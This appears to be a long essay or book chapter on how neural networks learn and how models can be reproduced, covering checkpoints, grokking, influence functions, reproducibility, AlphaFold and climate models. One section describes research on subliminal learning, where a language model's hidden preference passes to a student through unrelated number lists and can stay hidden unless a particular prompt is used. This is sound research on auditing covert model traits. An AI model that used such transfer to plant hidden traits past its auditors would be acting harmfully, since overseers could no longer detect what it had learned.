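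Suppose the finished pollen network contains units that respond to pores. A researcher can switch these units off and see whether the network's classifications get worse. If they do, the network now relies on those units. If nothing changes, the units could be left over from earlier in training or a side effect, and she can't tell which from the finished network. She could then switch off the same units in an early checkpoint. If that checkpoint stops recognising alder, the units once mattered, but if it still recognises alder, they were probably always a side effect. To find out whether the network needed them to develop something else, she would have to retrain it while preventing them from forming.

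None of these tests is conclusive. Switching off units can put a network into a state that never occurred in training, and Saphra warns that the network may then behave erratically for reasons unrelated to the units' normal role. Switching off units that the network normally uses may also do no harm, because another part of the network can take over their function.

Checkpoints can still rule out a plausible explanation, as they did in Saphra's own work. She and her co-authors trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random seeds, and the classifiers fell into clusters that handled new kinds of text differently. They suspected that some runs had become trapped in one region of possible weights, but those runs might just have been slower and would have joined the other cluster with more training. The checkpoints showed that runs near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached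 to it as training went on, although some other runs moved to the better cluster.

Saphra doesn't claim that every question about a model requires its training history. People can establish from the finished network that a neuron responds to a certain property, and they need experiments to support claims about causes whether or not anyone saved the checkpoints.

### A network that learned to add on a circle

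*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) follows one small network through training in unusual detail. The researchers trained the network to add numbers modulo 113, which means that counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, but with only one layer. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the researchers tested it on the rest.

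They worked out that the finished network adds by turning numbers into angles:

1. It converts each number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. It stores the angle as a cosine and a sine.
2. It combines the two inputs with the school formulas for adding angles, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is right and smaller otherwise.
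4. It adds up the results for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and gives the answer with the highest total.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would win by a very small margin. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores about 1.4.

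This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss rose sharply. When they kept only those five, it fell by 70%. The layer that converts the numbers also contained a sixth frequency that later parts of the network hardly used. It could be one of the leftovers Saphra describes or a side effect, and nobody could tell which from the finished weights alone.

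Test accuracy gives the misleading impression that the network suddenly discovered how to add. The network soon answered all its training questions correctly, but it did badly on new ones until about the 10,000th epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when its test accuracy rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues went back through training to see what had happened before the jump. At each stage, they measured how well the network did when they kept only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training questions when they removed them.

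| Epochs | Score on new questions | With only the five frequencies | Training questions without the five | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | poor | poor | improves | it memorises the answers |
| 1,400–9,400 | poor | starts to improve | gets worse | it builds the circular method |
| 9,400–14,000 | jumps | keeps improving | levels off | it sheds the memorised answers |

So the network had built the circular method well before its test accuracy improved, but the memorised answers had been interfering with it. The researchers attribute the change to weight decay, a setting that pushes all weights towards zero during training. The circular method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Training more networks supported this explanation. With less weight decay, test accuracy jumped much later, and without weight decay or some similar pressure,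 it didn't jump at all.

Saved checkpoints alone would not have revealed these phases. Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to track only because they had first reverse engineered the finished network, which they say took a lot of manual work even for a small network. They also can't predict when a jump will happen.

### How far do different runs agree?

We could learn little about other networks from the history of this one if another run had produced a completely different method. At first that seemed to have happened when Zhong and others trained similar networks with different settings. They found a method they called the "pizza", in which the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. Some networks used both methods at once.

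McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods are versions of one procedure. At frequency 14, numbers that are 8 apart look almost alike, so this frequency narrows the answer to a family such as 112, 7, 15 and 23. Another frequency gives a different family, and the right answer is the number in all of them. The researchers compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The researchers found the pattern in networks of two designs with one to four layers, across different random seeds.

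Whether two runs agree therefore depends on how closely we compare them. A scientist looking for general laws of learning may only need to know that both networks narrow down families of numbers, but an engineer who wants to repair one of them needs to know whether it adds angles or averages points.

For language models, the best evidence comes from checkpoints saved throughout training, which the developers of Pythia and OLMo publish. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the Pythia series, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The paper compared the models' performance, their internal representations and how their weights changed during training, and found training largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

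However, the published record was wrong about some of these models, which were supposed to have different starting weights but see the data in the same order. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, checked the checkpoints and found that the models had used the same seed for their starting weights. Anyone who compared them to learn whether starting weights matter would have found agreement, and could have wrongly concluded that the weights make little difference. Tang and colleagues had to train two new models to make the comparison properly.

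Checkpoints can also show when particular abilities appear. Nanda and colleagues cite work by McGrath and others on AlphaZero, which learned many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps and reinvented much of human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000. Someone who had only played against the finished program could not have known which it learned first.

### Which examples shaped an answer?

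The curator may care less about when the network learned something than about which photographs it learned it from. The direct test is to remove one photograph, train again and compare the results, but with 40,000 photographs this would take 40,000 training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. In words, the estimated change in the loss on a new case, if a training example z had been left out, is

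(1 ÷ number of examples) × slope for the new case × inverse of the curvature × slope for z

and in symbols

ΔL(new) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(new)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The slope for z, ∇L(z), measures how much the loss on that example changes as each weight changes. The curvature H measures how quickly the slope of the average training loss changes as the weights move. Where the curvature is strong, removing one example shifts the weights only a little. The slope for the new case converts that shift into a change in loss on that case. A negative result means the network would have done better on the new case without the example.

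Suppose a model has one weight, its estimate of a pollen grain's diameter, and its loss is half the squared error. Training on four grains that measure 21, 22, 23 and 30 micrometres sets the weight to their mean, 24. A new grain measures 22. The slope of the loss is 24 − 22 = 2 for the new grain and 24 − 30 = −6 for the largest training grain, and the curvature is 1. The formula therefore predicts that removing the largest grain would change the new grain's loss by ¼ × 2 × (−6) = −3. Retraining without that grain actually moves the weight to 22 and lowers the loss from 2 to 0. The formula correctly predicts that removing the grain lowers the loss, but it gives a loss of −1, which is impossible.

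The error arises because the formula extends a straight line from the present weights, and dropping one grain in four is too big a change for that to be accurate. Dropping one of 40,000 photographs is usually a small change, but dropping every alder slide from one collection is a big one.

The formula is also hard to apply to neural networks. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers often stop earlier. The loss of a large network may also be flat in some directions, in which case H has no inverse. People commonly fix this by adding a small constant to H, but the choice of constant affects the answer. For the pollen network's twenty million weights, H would have 400 trillion entries, so people would also have to approximate it.

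The formula also uses only the weights at the end of training. A photograph that steered the network towards the stain in the first hour might have little influence by the last hour. A photograph's influence also depends on the state of the network when it is trained on that photograph, so two networks with different starting weights can reach the same verdict because of different photographs, even if they were trained on all the photographs in the same order.

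A list of influential photographs is therefore best treated as a list of possible causes. If most of the photographs that influenced the alder classifications came from the pink collection, the developer would have good reason to retrain the network without them. But the list helps only if a person can see what the photographs have in common.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported cases in which a model picked up a trait that nobody could have seen in its training data, an effect they called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard any reply that contains anything else. Then they train a second copy of the original model, the student, on these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats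 more often than before. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point could matter. Let δ be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its liking for cats. If the student still has the original weights, the teacher's outputs on any input differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J records how much each output changes when each weight changes. Training the student to match the teacher's outputs moves its weights by

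step = η JᵀJ δ

where η is the step size. To see whether this step follows the teacher's change, multiply it by δ. The result is η|Jδ|², which can't be negative because it contains a square. So the student never moves against the teacher's change, even if the inputs have nothing to do with cats. This doesn't guarantee that the student will like cats, since most of its movement may be in other directions, and the calculation holds only for small changes. If the two models start from different weights, J is different for each and the argument fails.

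*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats a shared starting point for teacher and student as a requirement, on the grounds that the teacher acts essentially as a random network when it produces the numbers. Tang and colleagues tested this requirement on small models and found that a shared starting point isn't necessary. They compared each student with control students, which had learned from numbers produced by a model without the preference. The table gives the proportion of students that favoured the animal more than any control did, and those students' median gain in the probability of naming it.

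| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Some transfer occurred in every group, but it was far stronger when the teacher and student came from the same model. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after the students had trained so long that they had become worse at ordinary language. When students learned from the teacher's full list of next-word probabilities instead of its numbers, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

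Researchers also dispute how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) links it to LoRA, a form of training that saves computing resources by leaving a model's weights alone and training a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model. Nief and colleagues mainly used larger models trained to chat, so both results may be right for the models tested.

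Nief and colleagues also found that the trait can depend on the prompt. They trained one student with its usual opening instruction in place. Before training, it mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers with the instruction and 12.9% without it. A later user who tested the student without that instruction could easily miss the trait.

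The number lists contain a trace of the preference, but a reader would not recognise it. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the lists with random draws that preserved only how often the teacher began a list with each number. These scrambled lists still produced 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models, compared with 5–36% in OLMo models. An auditor could count the numbers and notice that some were too common, but she could not tell from the counts that the teacher liked dogs.

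Even testing a teacher's preferences isn't enough to predict what it will pass on to its students. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on ordinary-looking documents that mentioned how popular bears were. When these remarks came at the start of the documents instead of the end, the teachers' preference was about as strong, but their students picked up much less of it. Explaining the difference requires knowing what the teachers were trained on.

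The same researchers used Pythia's checkpoints to find out when in training models become able to pass on a preference through numbers. Teachers built from early checkpoints had a nearly perfect preference for the chosen animal but passed little of it to their students. At later checkpoints, the amount passed on rose sharply, though the timing and size of the rise varied between runs. The abilities to pass on a preference and to pick one up developed separately. For example, teachers built from the checkpoint at 85,000 steps influenced students from later checkpoints more than they influenced students from their own checkpoint.

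To find out what a model may have inherited, someone needs to know what is in its training data, which model produced that data, what that model had learned from, and whether the two models share an ancestor. The relevant ancestor may be several generations back, since *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that a trait fades only slowly once it has reached the first student in a chain of models.

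The original model from which a student was trained can also serve as evidence. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify traits the student acquired in training, without the training data, by comparing the change in the student's weights with directions for words in the original model. An auditor who has only the student can't use this method because she can't calculate how the weights changed.

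### Would a complete record make learning clear?

The pollen developer could have kept everything from her training run. At four bytes per weight, one checkpoint of her network takes 80 megabytes, so saving one at each of 50,000 steps would take four terabytes, which fits on a single disk. She could have stored the code, the settings and the photographs alongside the checkpoints.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that even having the code, settings and data would not make the learning clear. Learning opacity is their term for people's lack of understanding of how a network's weights change during training and of the phenomena that accompany the change. It is broader than Søgaard's training-opacity, which concerns only how the data produced the weights. Someone with the code, settings and data has a fully accurate description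 of the training process, but they argue that she can still be unable to say what a change to it would do, for three reasons that also make ecosystems and the weather hard to understand.

Training is sensitive to the starting weights. Developers draw these at random from some range, and in one study a different range changed the error on new data by up to 12%. In another, a network learned with one method of choosing the starting weights and failed to learn at all with another. The gradient used to change each weight also depends on all the other weights, so every change alters the gradient for the next step. The data and their order matter too. Bengio and others taught a network to recognise shapes by starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving on to more varied ones, and its final performance depended on when they made the switch.

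Koh and Liang changed one training image imperceptibly, and the network trained on it reversed its classifications of 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl conclude that people sometimes can't foresee the effect of training data by looking at them. This is true, but Koh and Liang foresaw the effect by using influence functions to calculate which change to make.

Stein and Raidl say that learning opacity is not due to a cognitive limitation. But by understanding they mainly mean something close to de Regt's intelligibility, the ability to anticipate characteristic results without exact calculation. Whether someone can do that depends on her mind and training as well as on the process. Their argument shows that access isn't enough for understanding, but not that people's limits have nothing to do with the opacity.

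Stein and Raidl's evidence about starting weights is also weaker than the comparison with weather suggests. In weather, a tiny difference in the starting state can grow into a very different outcome. But in the studies they cite, researchers changed the whole range from which the starting weights are drawn, and Stein and Raidl acknowledge that one can dispute whether this is a small change. One of the studies also helps explain the effect. If the range is badly chosen, many units start out where their output hardly responds to their input, and the weights feeding them learn very slowly. A developer who knows this can anticipate the slow learning without running the network.

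Stein and Raidl suspect that some learning opacity can't be removed, because a network without these three properties would not learn in the same way. They may be right about the exact path of every weight, but the argument is less convincing for coarser descriptions, which they recommend looking for. They list grokking among the surprises of training, but Nanda and colleagues explained one instance of it briefly, by describing three phases and the role of weight decay. Nobody knows yet how many features of larger networks have such short explanations.

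A dozen checkpoints might be enough to show the museum when the pollen network switched from relying on pores to relying on the stain. Even with a complete record, it is harder to tell why the network switched, because the record covers only one run and identifying a cause requires knowing what would have happened without it. To find the cause, someone would have to train the network again with the photographs in another order, with other starting weights, or without the pink slides. The answer might be no more definite than "eight runs out of ten end up relying on the stain".

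## Can later scientists rebuild a model from what was published?

Someone would have to train the pollen network ten times to find out whether eight runs out of ten end up relying on the stain, and the museum no longer has the photographs needed to do this. If the developer published a paper about her method, a stranger could write a similar program, train it on his own photographs, and probably get a useful pollen network. Whether that counts as rebuilding her network depends on what people want from a rebuilt model.

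### Four grades of reconstruction

Scientists who call a model reproducible may have any of four activities in mind, and each requires the makers to leave something different behind.

| Grade | What a later scientist does | What it takes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | runs the same code with the same weights | code, weights, inputs, software that still works | the same numbers, or nearly |
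| Retraining | trains the same design on the same data | code, data, settings, computing power | a new model with a similar score |
| Reimplementing | writes new code from the description | a complete description, data, computing power | a new model, and a test of the description |
| Re-deriving | designs the model again from the reasons behind it | the purpose, the constraints, the rejected alternatives | a model that may differ where circumstances have changed |

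Rerunning a model reproduces its numbers but doesn't by itself explain them. If the museum's program reports 31% birch for a slide on Monday and again on Friday, the curator knows only that the program still works. Similarly, a second network that scores as well as the first confirms that the training procedure works but doesn't show what the network learned. Rerunning and retraining become informative when someone changes something, for example by running the network on grey grains or training it without the pink slides.

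Reimplementing takes more understanding, because a person can't easily program a step that she can't follow. By the end she has much of what Naur called a theory, at least of the training procedure. She may still copy a step without knowing its purpose. If the published procedure includes shrinking every photograph to 200 pixels across, she will do it, even if the developer did it only because of a slow computer. Someone who re-derived the network from the developer's reasons would use larger photographs.

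Re-deriving a design gives the best understanding of it, but it can't supply the weights unless the network is as tiny as the one that computes "exclusive or". A later scientist would have to train the pollen network again, and the new weights would differ from the originals. Whichever grade she reaches, she still has to investigate what the finished network has learned.

Many recent papers provide enough for at least one of these activities. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) used a language model in *RECLAIM* to classify 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, by what they released. A third came with code, data and weights. Another 44% lacked the weights but had what a reader would need to retrain the model, and 13% had no code. People checked the classification only for the papers used in a later test. The scheme also didn't cover whether authors had explained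 their choices, which re-deriving requires.

### The same code returns the same mistakes

In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London, led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, used a simulation later known as CovidSim to estimate that the new coronavirus would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything to slow it. The estimate influenced the government's decision to impose a lockdown. Outsiders asked to see the code, which Ferguson said was thousands of lines of undocumented C code he had written more than thirteen years earlier to model influenza. With help from outside software engineers, the team cleaned up the code and published it that spring.

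Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge then reran the report's main calculations with the published version, and most of his numbers were within about 5% of the originals. This answered a reasonable suspicion that nobody else could reproduce the report's results with the code. But Eglen could do this without knowing why each line was there, and he would have got the same numbers even if an assumption about the virus had been wrong.

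Once people could run CovidSim, they could also experiment on it. Edeling and others reported in 2021 that 19 of its 940 inputs had the most effect on its predictions, and that uncertainty about those 19 could grow by up to 300% in the output. Readers can interpret this result because the inputs have names, such as the time between infection and becoming infectious. They could not interpret a similar study of the pollen network in the same way, because its weights have no names.

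Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the data analysis is correct, so getting the same numbers again is not enough. They focus mainly on leakage, in which a flaw in the data or the testing procedure gives a model information it won't have when people use it on new cases. Leakage usually makes a model look better than it is.

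The pollen developer could have caused it innocently. Suppose she had only 50 photographs of a rare species and put ten copies of each into her collection so that the network would see them more often. Suppose she then set aside a random fifth of the collection for testing. Almost every test photograph of that species would have an identical copy among the training photographs, because the chance that its other nine copies all landed in the test set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The network could score well on the species by memorising 50 pictures, and anyone who reran her code would get the same inflated score.

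Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers, covering 17 fields, that had identified leakage in 294 studies. They consider this a lower bound, since most of the reviewers had read only the published papers, not the code. We can't infer from this count what share of all such research has the problem. Two years later, *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a review of cancer biomarkers, still described leakage as a recurring problem in that field.

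Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage. Some are basic errors, such as testing a model on its own training data, but others are visible only to someone who knows the subject. One study predicted high blood pressure from records that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Another reported predicting gene mutations in new patients, but its model was tested on further images from patients it had been trained on.

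They also reanalysed research on predicting civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models did far better than logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted factors and turns the total into a probability. Every paper in their review that made this claim suffered from leakage. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do meaningfully better. To find this out, they had to examine how each analysis handled its data as well as run it.

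### Why a retrained model may disagree with the original

Suppose two networks only have to decide whether a grain is birch, and each is right 90% of the time. When one is right and the other wrong, they disagree. When both are wrong, they agree, because there are only two answers. So

share of disagreement = 0.1 + 0.1 − 2 × (share that both get wrong)

If two networks each misclassify 10% of the grains and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the grains, and they disagree on 18%. Their disagreement can range from 0%, if they make exactly the same mistakes, to 20%, if they never misclassify the same grain. Two networks trained on the same photographs would probably have trouble with many of the same grains and disagree on fewer than 18%, but their equal scores don't guarantee this.

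How much the disagreement matters depends on the use. The two networks might disagree on 180 of 1,000 grains, with the first labeling 90 of these as birch and the second labeling the other 90 as birch. Their birch totals would then match, so a museum that wants only the share of birch could get the same figure from either network. A botanist who picks out individual grains for closer study would get a different set from each.

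Rounding can make retrained networks differ even when they share the same starting weights and the same order of data. In the usual number format, a computer that adds 0.1 and 0.2, then 0.3, gets 0.6000000000000001, but if it adds 0.2 and 0.3, then 0.1, it gets 0.6. The chips that train networks split long sums among many small processors, and they may combine the parts in a different order each time. The resulting differences can grow over thousands of training steps. Software can often force a fixed order, which slows training somewhat, but another type of chip may still round differently. The pollen developer could therefore be sure of repeating her training exactly only on a matching machine with matching software.

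Someone who retrains a model can reasonably expect a score similar to the published one, but needs to know how similar. Salunkhe and colleagues used AI agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, to try to reproduce results from 100 of the NeurIPS papers. In 76 of 400 attempts, an agent followed a procedure faithful to the paper but still missed the published number by more than the allowed margin. The researchers couldn't tell how many of these misses came from the agents' errors and how many from chance differences between runs or machines. Reporting the results of ten runs helps, because a later scientist can see whether her own result falls within their range.

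### What scientists learned by retraining AlphaFold

Google DeepMind released the weights and prediction code for AlphaFold2, a version of its protein-folding program, but not the training code or the prepared data. Biologists could therefore rerun AlphaFold2 but not retrain it. An academic group wrote its own version, OpenFold, with training code that anyone can use.

*OpenProteinSet* describes a test of OpenFold, the rebuilt version of AlphaFold2, on 90 protein domains from CASP15, a structure-prediction contest. On a 0-to-100 scale of how closely a prediction matches the measured shape, OpenFold averaged 73.8 and AlphaFold2 74.6, a difference well within the uncertainty. OpenFold did at least as well as AlphaFold2 on exactly half of the targets. Although the two models are nearly equal on average, a biologist studying a particular protein might still get a better prediction from one of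 them.

OpenFold depended partly on the original model. Its training set included predicted structures for about 270,000 proteins, which the group generated with AlphaFold2's weights because training another model to do this would have cost too much. *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction* describes OpenFold as trained from scratch, which is true of its weights but not of all its data. If Google DeepMind had not released the AlphaFold2 weights, this reconstruction would have been considerably more expensive.

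By retraining the model, the OpenFold group learned things they could not have learned from the finished AlphaFold2. Because they controlled the training, they could examine the model at intermediate stages. The review *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* reports that separate runs went through a similar progression, starting with a one-dimensional representation of a protein's structure. The group also deliberately limited the training data and found that OpenFold still did surprisingly well when whole classes of local structure were nearly missing.

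Other biologists wanted to know whether AlphaFold2 had learned general principles of folding or had memorised some of its answers. They studied proteins that switch between two very different shapes, since AlphaFold2 had correctly predicted both shapes of some of them. AlphaFold2's own training set wasn't available, so *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* compared these proteins with the 132,000 protein chains in OpenFold's training set and found all of them there. This makes memorisation possible, but the evidence is indirect because the two training sets may differ.

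Bryant and Noé's CFold allows a more direct test because they retrained the AlphaFold2 design on data from which they had removed proteins' alternative shapes. CFold predicted 57% of the missing shapes correctly, as *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports, but mainly where the two shapes were fairly similar, and it consistently failed on proteins that switch folds. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* (Schafer and Porter, 2025) also uses CFold to test how well the design predicts shapes missing from its training data. CFold was trained on less data than AlphaFold2, which may explain some of its failures, but its results still make it hard to believe that AlphaFold2 derived these shapes from general principles.

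The company was less open with the next version, AlphaFold 3. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code. Readers got pseudocode, which describes a program's steps but can't be run, and access to a web server that limited how many predictions they could make and which molecules they could include. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest. In November the company released the code for making predictions and gave the weights to academics who applied for them. By then, several groups had begun writing their own versions from the description. Between May and November, outsiders had a better chance of reimplementing AlphaFold 3 than of running the original on their own computers, so the four grades don't have to be reached in order.

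### Can a description replace the code?

In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Edward Raff describes trying to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code. He succeeded with 162, or 64%. Having the code doesn't guarantee success. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites an attempt to reproduce eight papers on language processing from open code and data, in which only 25% succeeded. The two attempts covered different papers and defined success differently, so they don't show that descriptions work better than code. But some researchers worry that authors who release code will write their descriptions less carefully.

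Since 2025, researchers have tested systematically whether AI agents can do this work. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave agents 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference and told them to write all the code without looking at the authors' code. For each paper, the researchers worked with one of its authors to divide the main results into a tree of smaller and smaller tasks, until each was simple enough to pass or fail. The 20 trees contain 8,316 of these simplest tasks. An agent's score is the weighted share of them that it passed, and it gets some credit for writing suitable code even if it never matches the paper's results.

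The best agent in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. The researchers also recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. This comparison slightly favours the people because it uses their best attempts but o1's average over repeated runs. o1 was ahead in the early hours but made little progress after the first hour, while the people improved slowly and overtook it after about a day.

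The test also suggests how much a published paper leaves out. The conference had selected these papers for special attention, but they still did not specify everything, so Starace and colleagues gave every participant a list of clarifications from each paper's authors. A later user can't ask the authors and would have to guess at those details. Starace and colleagues add that the authors' own code was often incomplete or faulty, so a later user can't rely on it to settle every question either.

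Scores have risen since then. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 33.7% for AiScientist, a team of agents built on the language model GLM-5, and 29.5% for OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5. These results aren't strictly comparable with those of 2025, because the agents had more time and different hardware, and a different language model graded the work. AiScientist's scores on individual papers ranged from 8% to 61%. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2-Codex did better than its earlier models on ten of the 20 papers.

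AiScientist also includes a small test of how much written records help. Its agents start each task with no memory of earlier ones, so they keep plans, logs and diagnoses of failures in shared files for the next agent to read. When Chen and colleagues removed this system, the score fell by 6.4 points. Naur and his critics had no such comparison to cite. The test used teams of language models, which may use notes differently from people, but it supports the view that written records can replace at least some of what a predecessor knew.

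Salunkhe and colleagues tested how much a paper's released materials help AI agents reproduce it. Their best agents reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and weights, 27% of those that lacked weights, and 15% of those without code. The agents' most common error was writing a whole method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper. Agents that succeeded usually made such checks before they used much computing time. For seven papers, the released files gave a setting that differed from the one in the paper, so an agent that followed the paper could run something different from the released version. The researchers left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and stronger agents may well do better.

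Coding agents can also produce conflicting results when checking the same paper. In a 19-day event in 2026, more than 1,200 participants used agents to check claims from 2,226 conference papers. They fully reproduced 266 papers, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242, according to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a paper is wrong, and a single success may need checking too.

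*PRBench* (2026) tested agents on 30 physics papers. They scored moderately well on understanding the methods but consistently failed to reproduce the data. The best agent scored 34% overall, and none completed a reproduction from beginning to end. Similarly, people can often explain a method long before they can make it work.

If agents become good at reimplementing models, scientists will recover many that would otherwise be lost. But a person who asks an agent to reimplement a model doesn't have to understand the method, as they would if they did the work themselves. The museum could then own a rebuilt pollen program that no one there, and perhaps no one anywhere, has read.

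### Models that exist only on a company's server

Unlike the museum, researchers who study a language model through a company's website can't keep a copy. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing programs. The blog *AI Snake Oil* estimated that about a hundred papers had used it. After protests, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access. The company now uses the name for a different product, the coding agent that Chen and colleagues tested.

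Even while a model is available, its name may not identify a single version. In August 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while Codex and ChatGPT Work users kept the July version. OpenAI distinguished the two by month in its safety document. A scientist who writes only that she used GPT-5.6 Sol in August hasn't told readers which weights produced her results.

The tests of agents have the same weakness. Starace and colleagues graded PaperBench with o3-mini, Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4, and Salunkhe and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5. If a company withdraws the grading model, nobody can score a new agent in quite the same way. Salunkhe and colleagues did exclude 15 of the papers they audited because the experiments depended on paid or closed services.

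Some developers have promised to keep old weights. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. When OpenAI retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would keep the weights on a special hard drive for future historians.

Such promises prevent an irreversible loss, because retraining cannot exactly recreate deleted weights. But a company can preserve weights without letting anyone use them, and a promise that lasts only as long as the company does gives no protection if it fails. To repeat an old experiment, a historian would also need software that can run the model, any instructions the company added to users' questions, and the settings that controlled how the model picked its words.

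Researchers can protect their work without waiting for the companies. If they publish every question they ask a model and every answer it gives, later readers can check the analysis even though they can't ask anything new. Researchers can also repeat the main experiments on a model whose weights anyone may download and keep.

### When only the results travel

Many people rely on models they never run. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project collects results from climate models around the world, and water managers, ecologists and health researchers use the data. *Climate Models for Guiding Action*, by Winsberg, Morrison and Harvard, describes what can go wrong when these users don't know what the modellers know about where the data are reliable.

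Modellers originally built most of these models to answer global questions, such as how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and simplified whatever mattered little for that purpose. The results may therefore contain what Winsberg and colleagues call pseudo-detail, local features that help the global calculation but don't describe the place accurately. Some models include wetlands on coasts that have none, because the wetlands solve a technical problem in joining land and sea. Tuned and entrenched cloud settings are another example.

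The Great Lakes appear in many climate models, but a study by Briley and others found that two-thirds of the models in an earlier round of the project lacked processes needed to simulate the lakes' temperature and ice reliably. The modellers had a good reason to leave these processes out, since they make little difference to global warming. But nobody can tell from a map with the lakes in the right places that the processes are missing, so someone planning for floods in Michigan might assume that the models account for the lakes' effect on local rain and snow.

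For the Upper Colorado River, one model's projections of runoff, the water that reaches the river, looked sound because they agreed with those of other models. Lehner and others found that the model greatly misjudged how runoff responds to both precipitation and temperature, and that the two errors happened to cancel.

A model can get the total right in one case while getting the separate effects wrong, and then fail in another case. Suppose runoff rises by 2% for every 1% of extra precipitation and falls by 5% for every degree of warming. With 5% more precipitation and one degree of warming, runoff rises by 10 − 5, or 5%. A model that gives precipitation half its real effect and warming none also predicts a 5% rise. With the same precipitation and three degrees of warming, runoff falls by 5%, but the model still predicts a 5% rise. A water manager who had checked only the first total would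 wrongly plan for more water.

Data can also be good enough for one question but not for another. Blooms of toxic algae in the Gulf of Mexico, known as red tides, depend on a warm current that the better climate models simulate well. Officials could use data from these models to predict when a bloom will start. But they mainly want to make blooms less severe. That requires information about nutrients from rivers and dust from the Sahara, and the models leave much of this out.

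Users can find some of these problems themselves. The planner in Michigan could compare a model's lake ice with past records, if she knew to check it. Feeding the global model's results into a more detailed regional model often doesn't help, because errors in the global model carry over and the regional model adds its own assumptions.

Winsberg and colleagues argue that modellers have a moral duty to state which questions their models can and can't answer reliably, and that people who use the results share that duty. They suggest, among other things, publishing guidance sheets that compare models for particular uses, much as consumer magazines compare washing machines. They acknowledge that assessing a model separately for every user might take too much work.

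Modellers can't foresee every use, so even a good guidance sheet will have gaps. Including the reasons for the main simplifications would help. A warning against using a model for rainfall in Michigan doesn't help someone who studies fish in Lake Superior. But if the sheet also explains that the modellers gave the lakes no depth because they only needed global temperatures, she can work out that she needs a different model.

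## Must scientists understand a model before they rely on its results?

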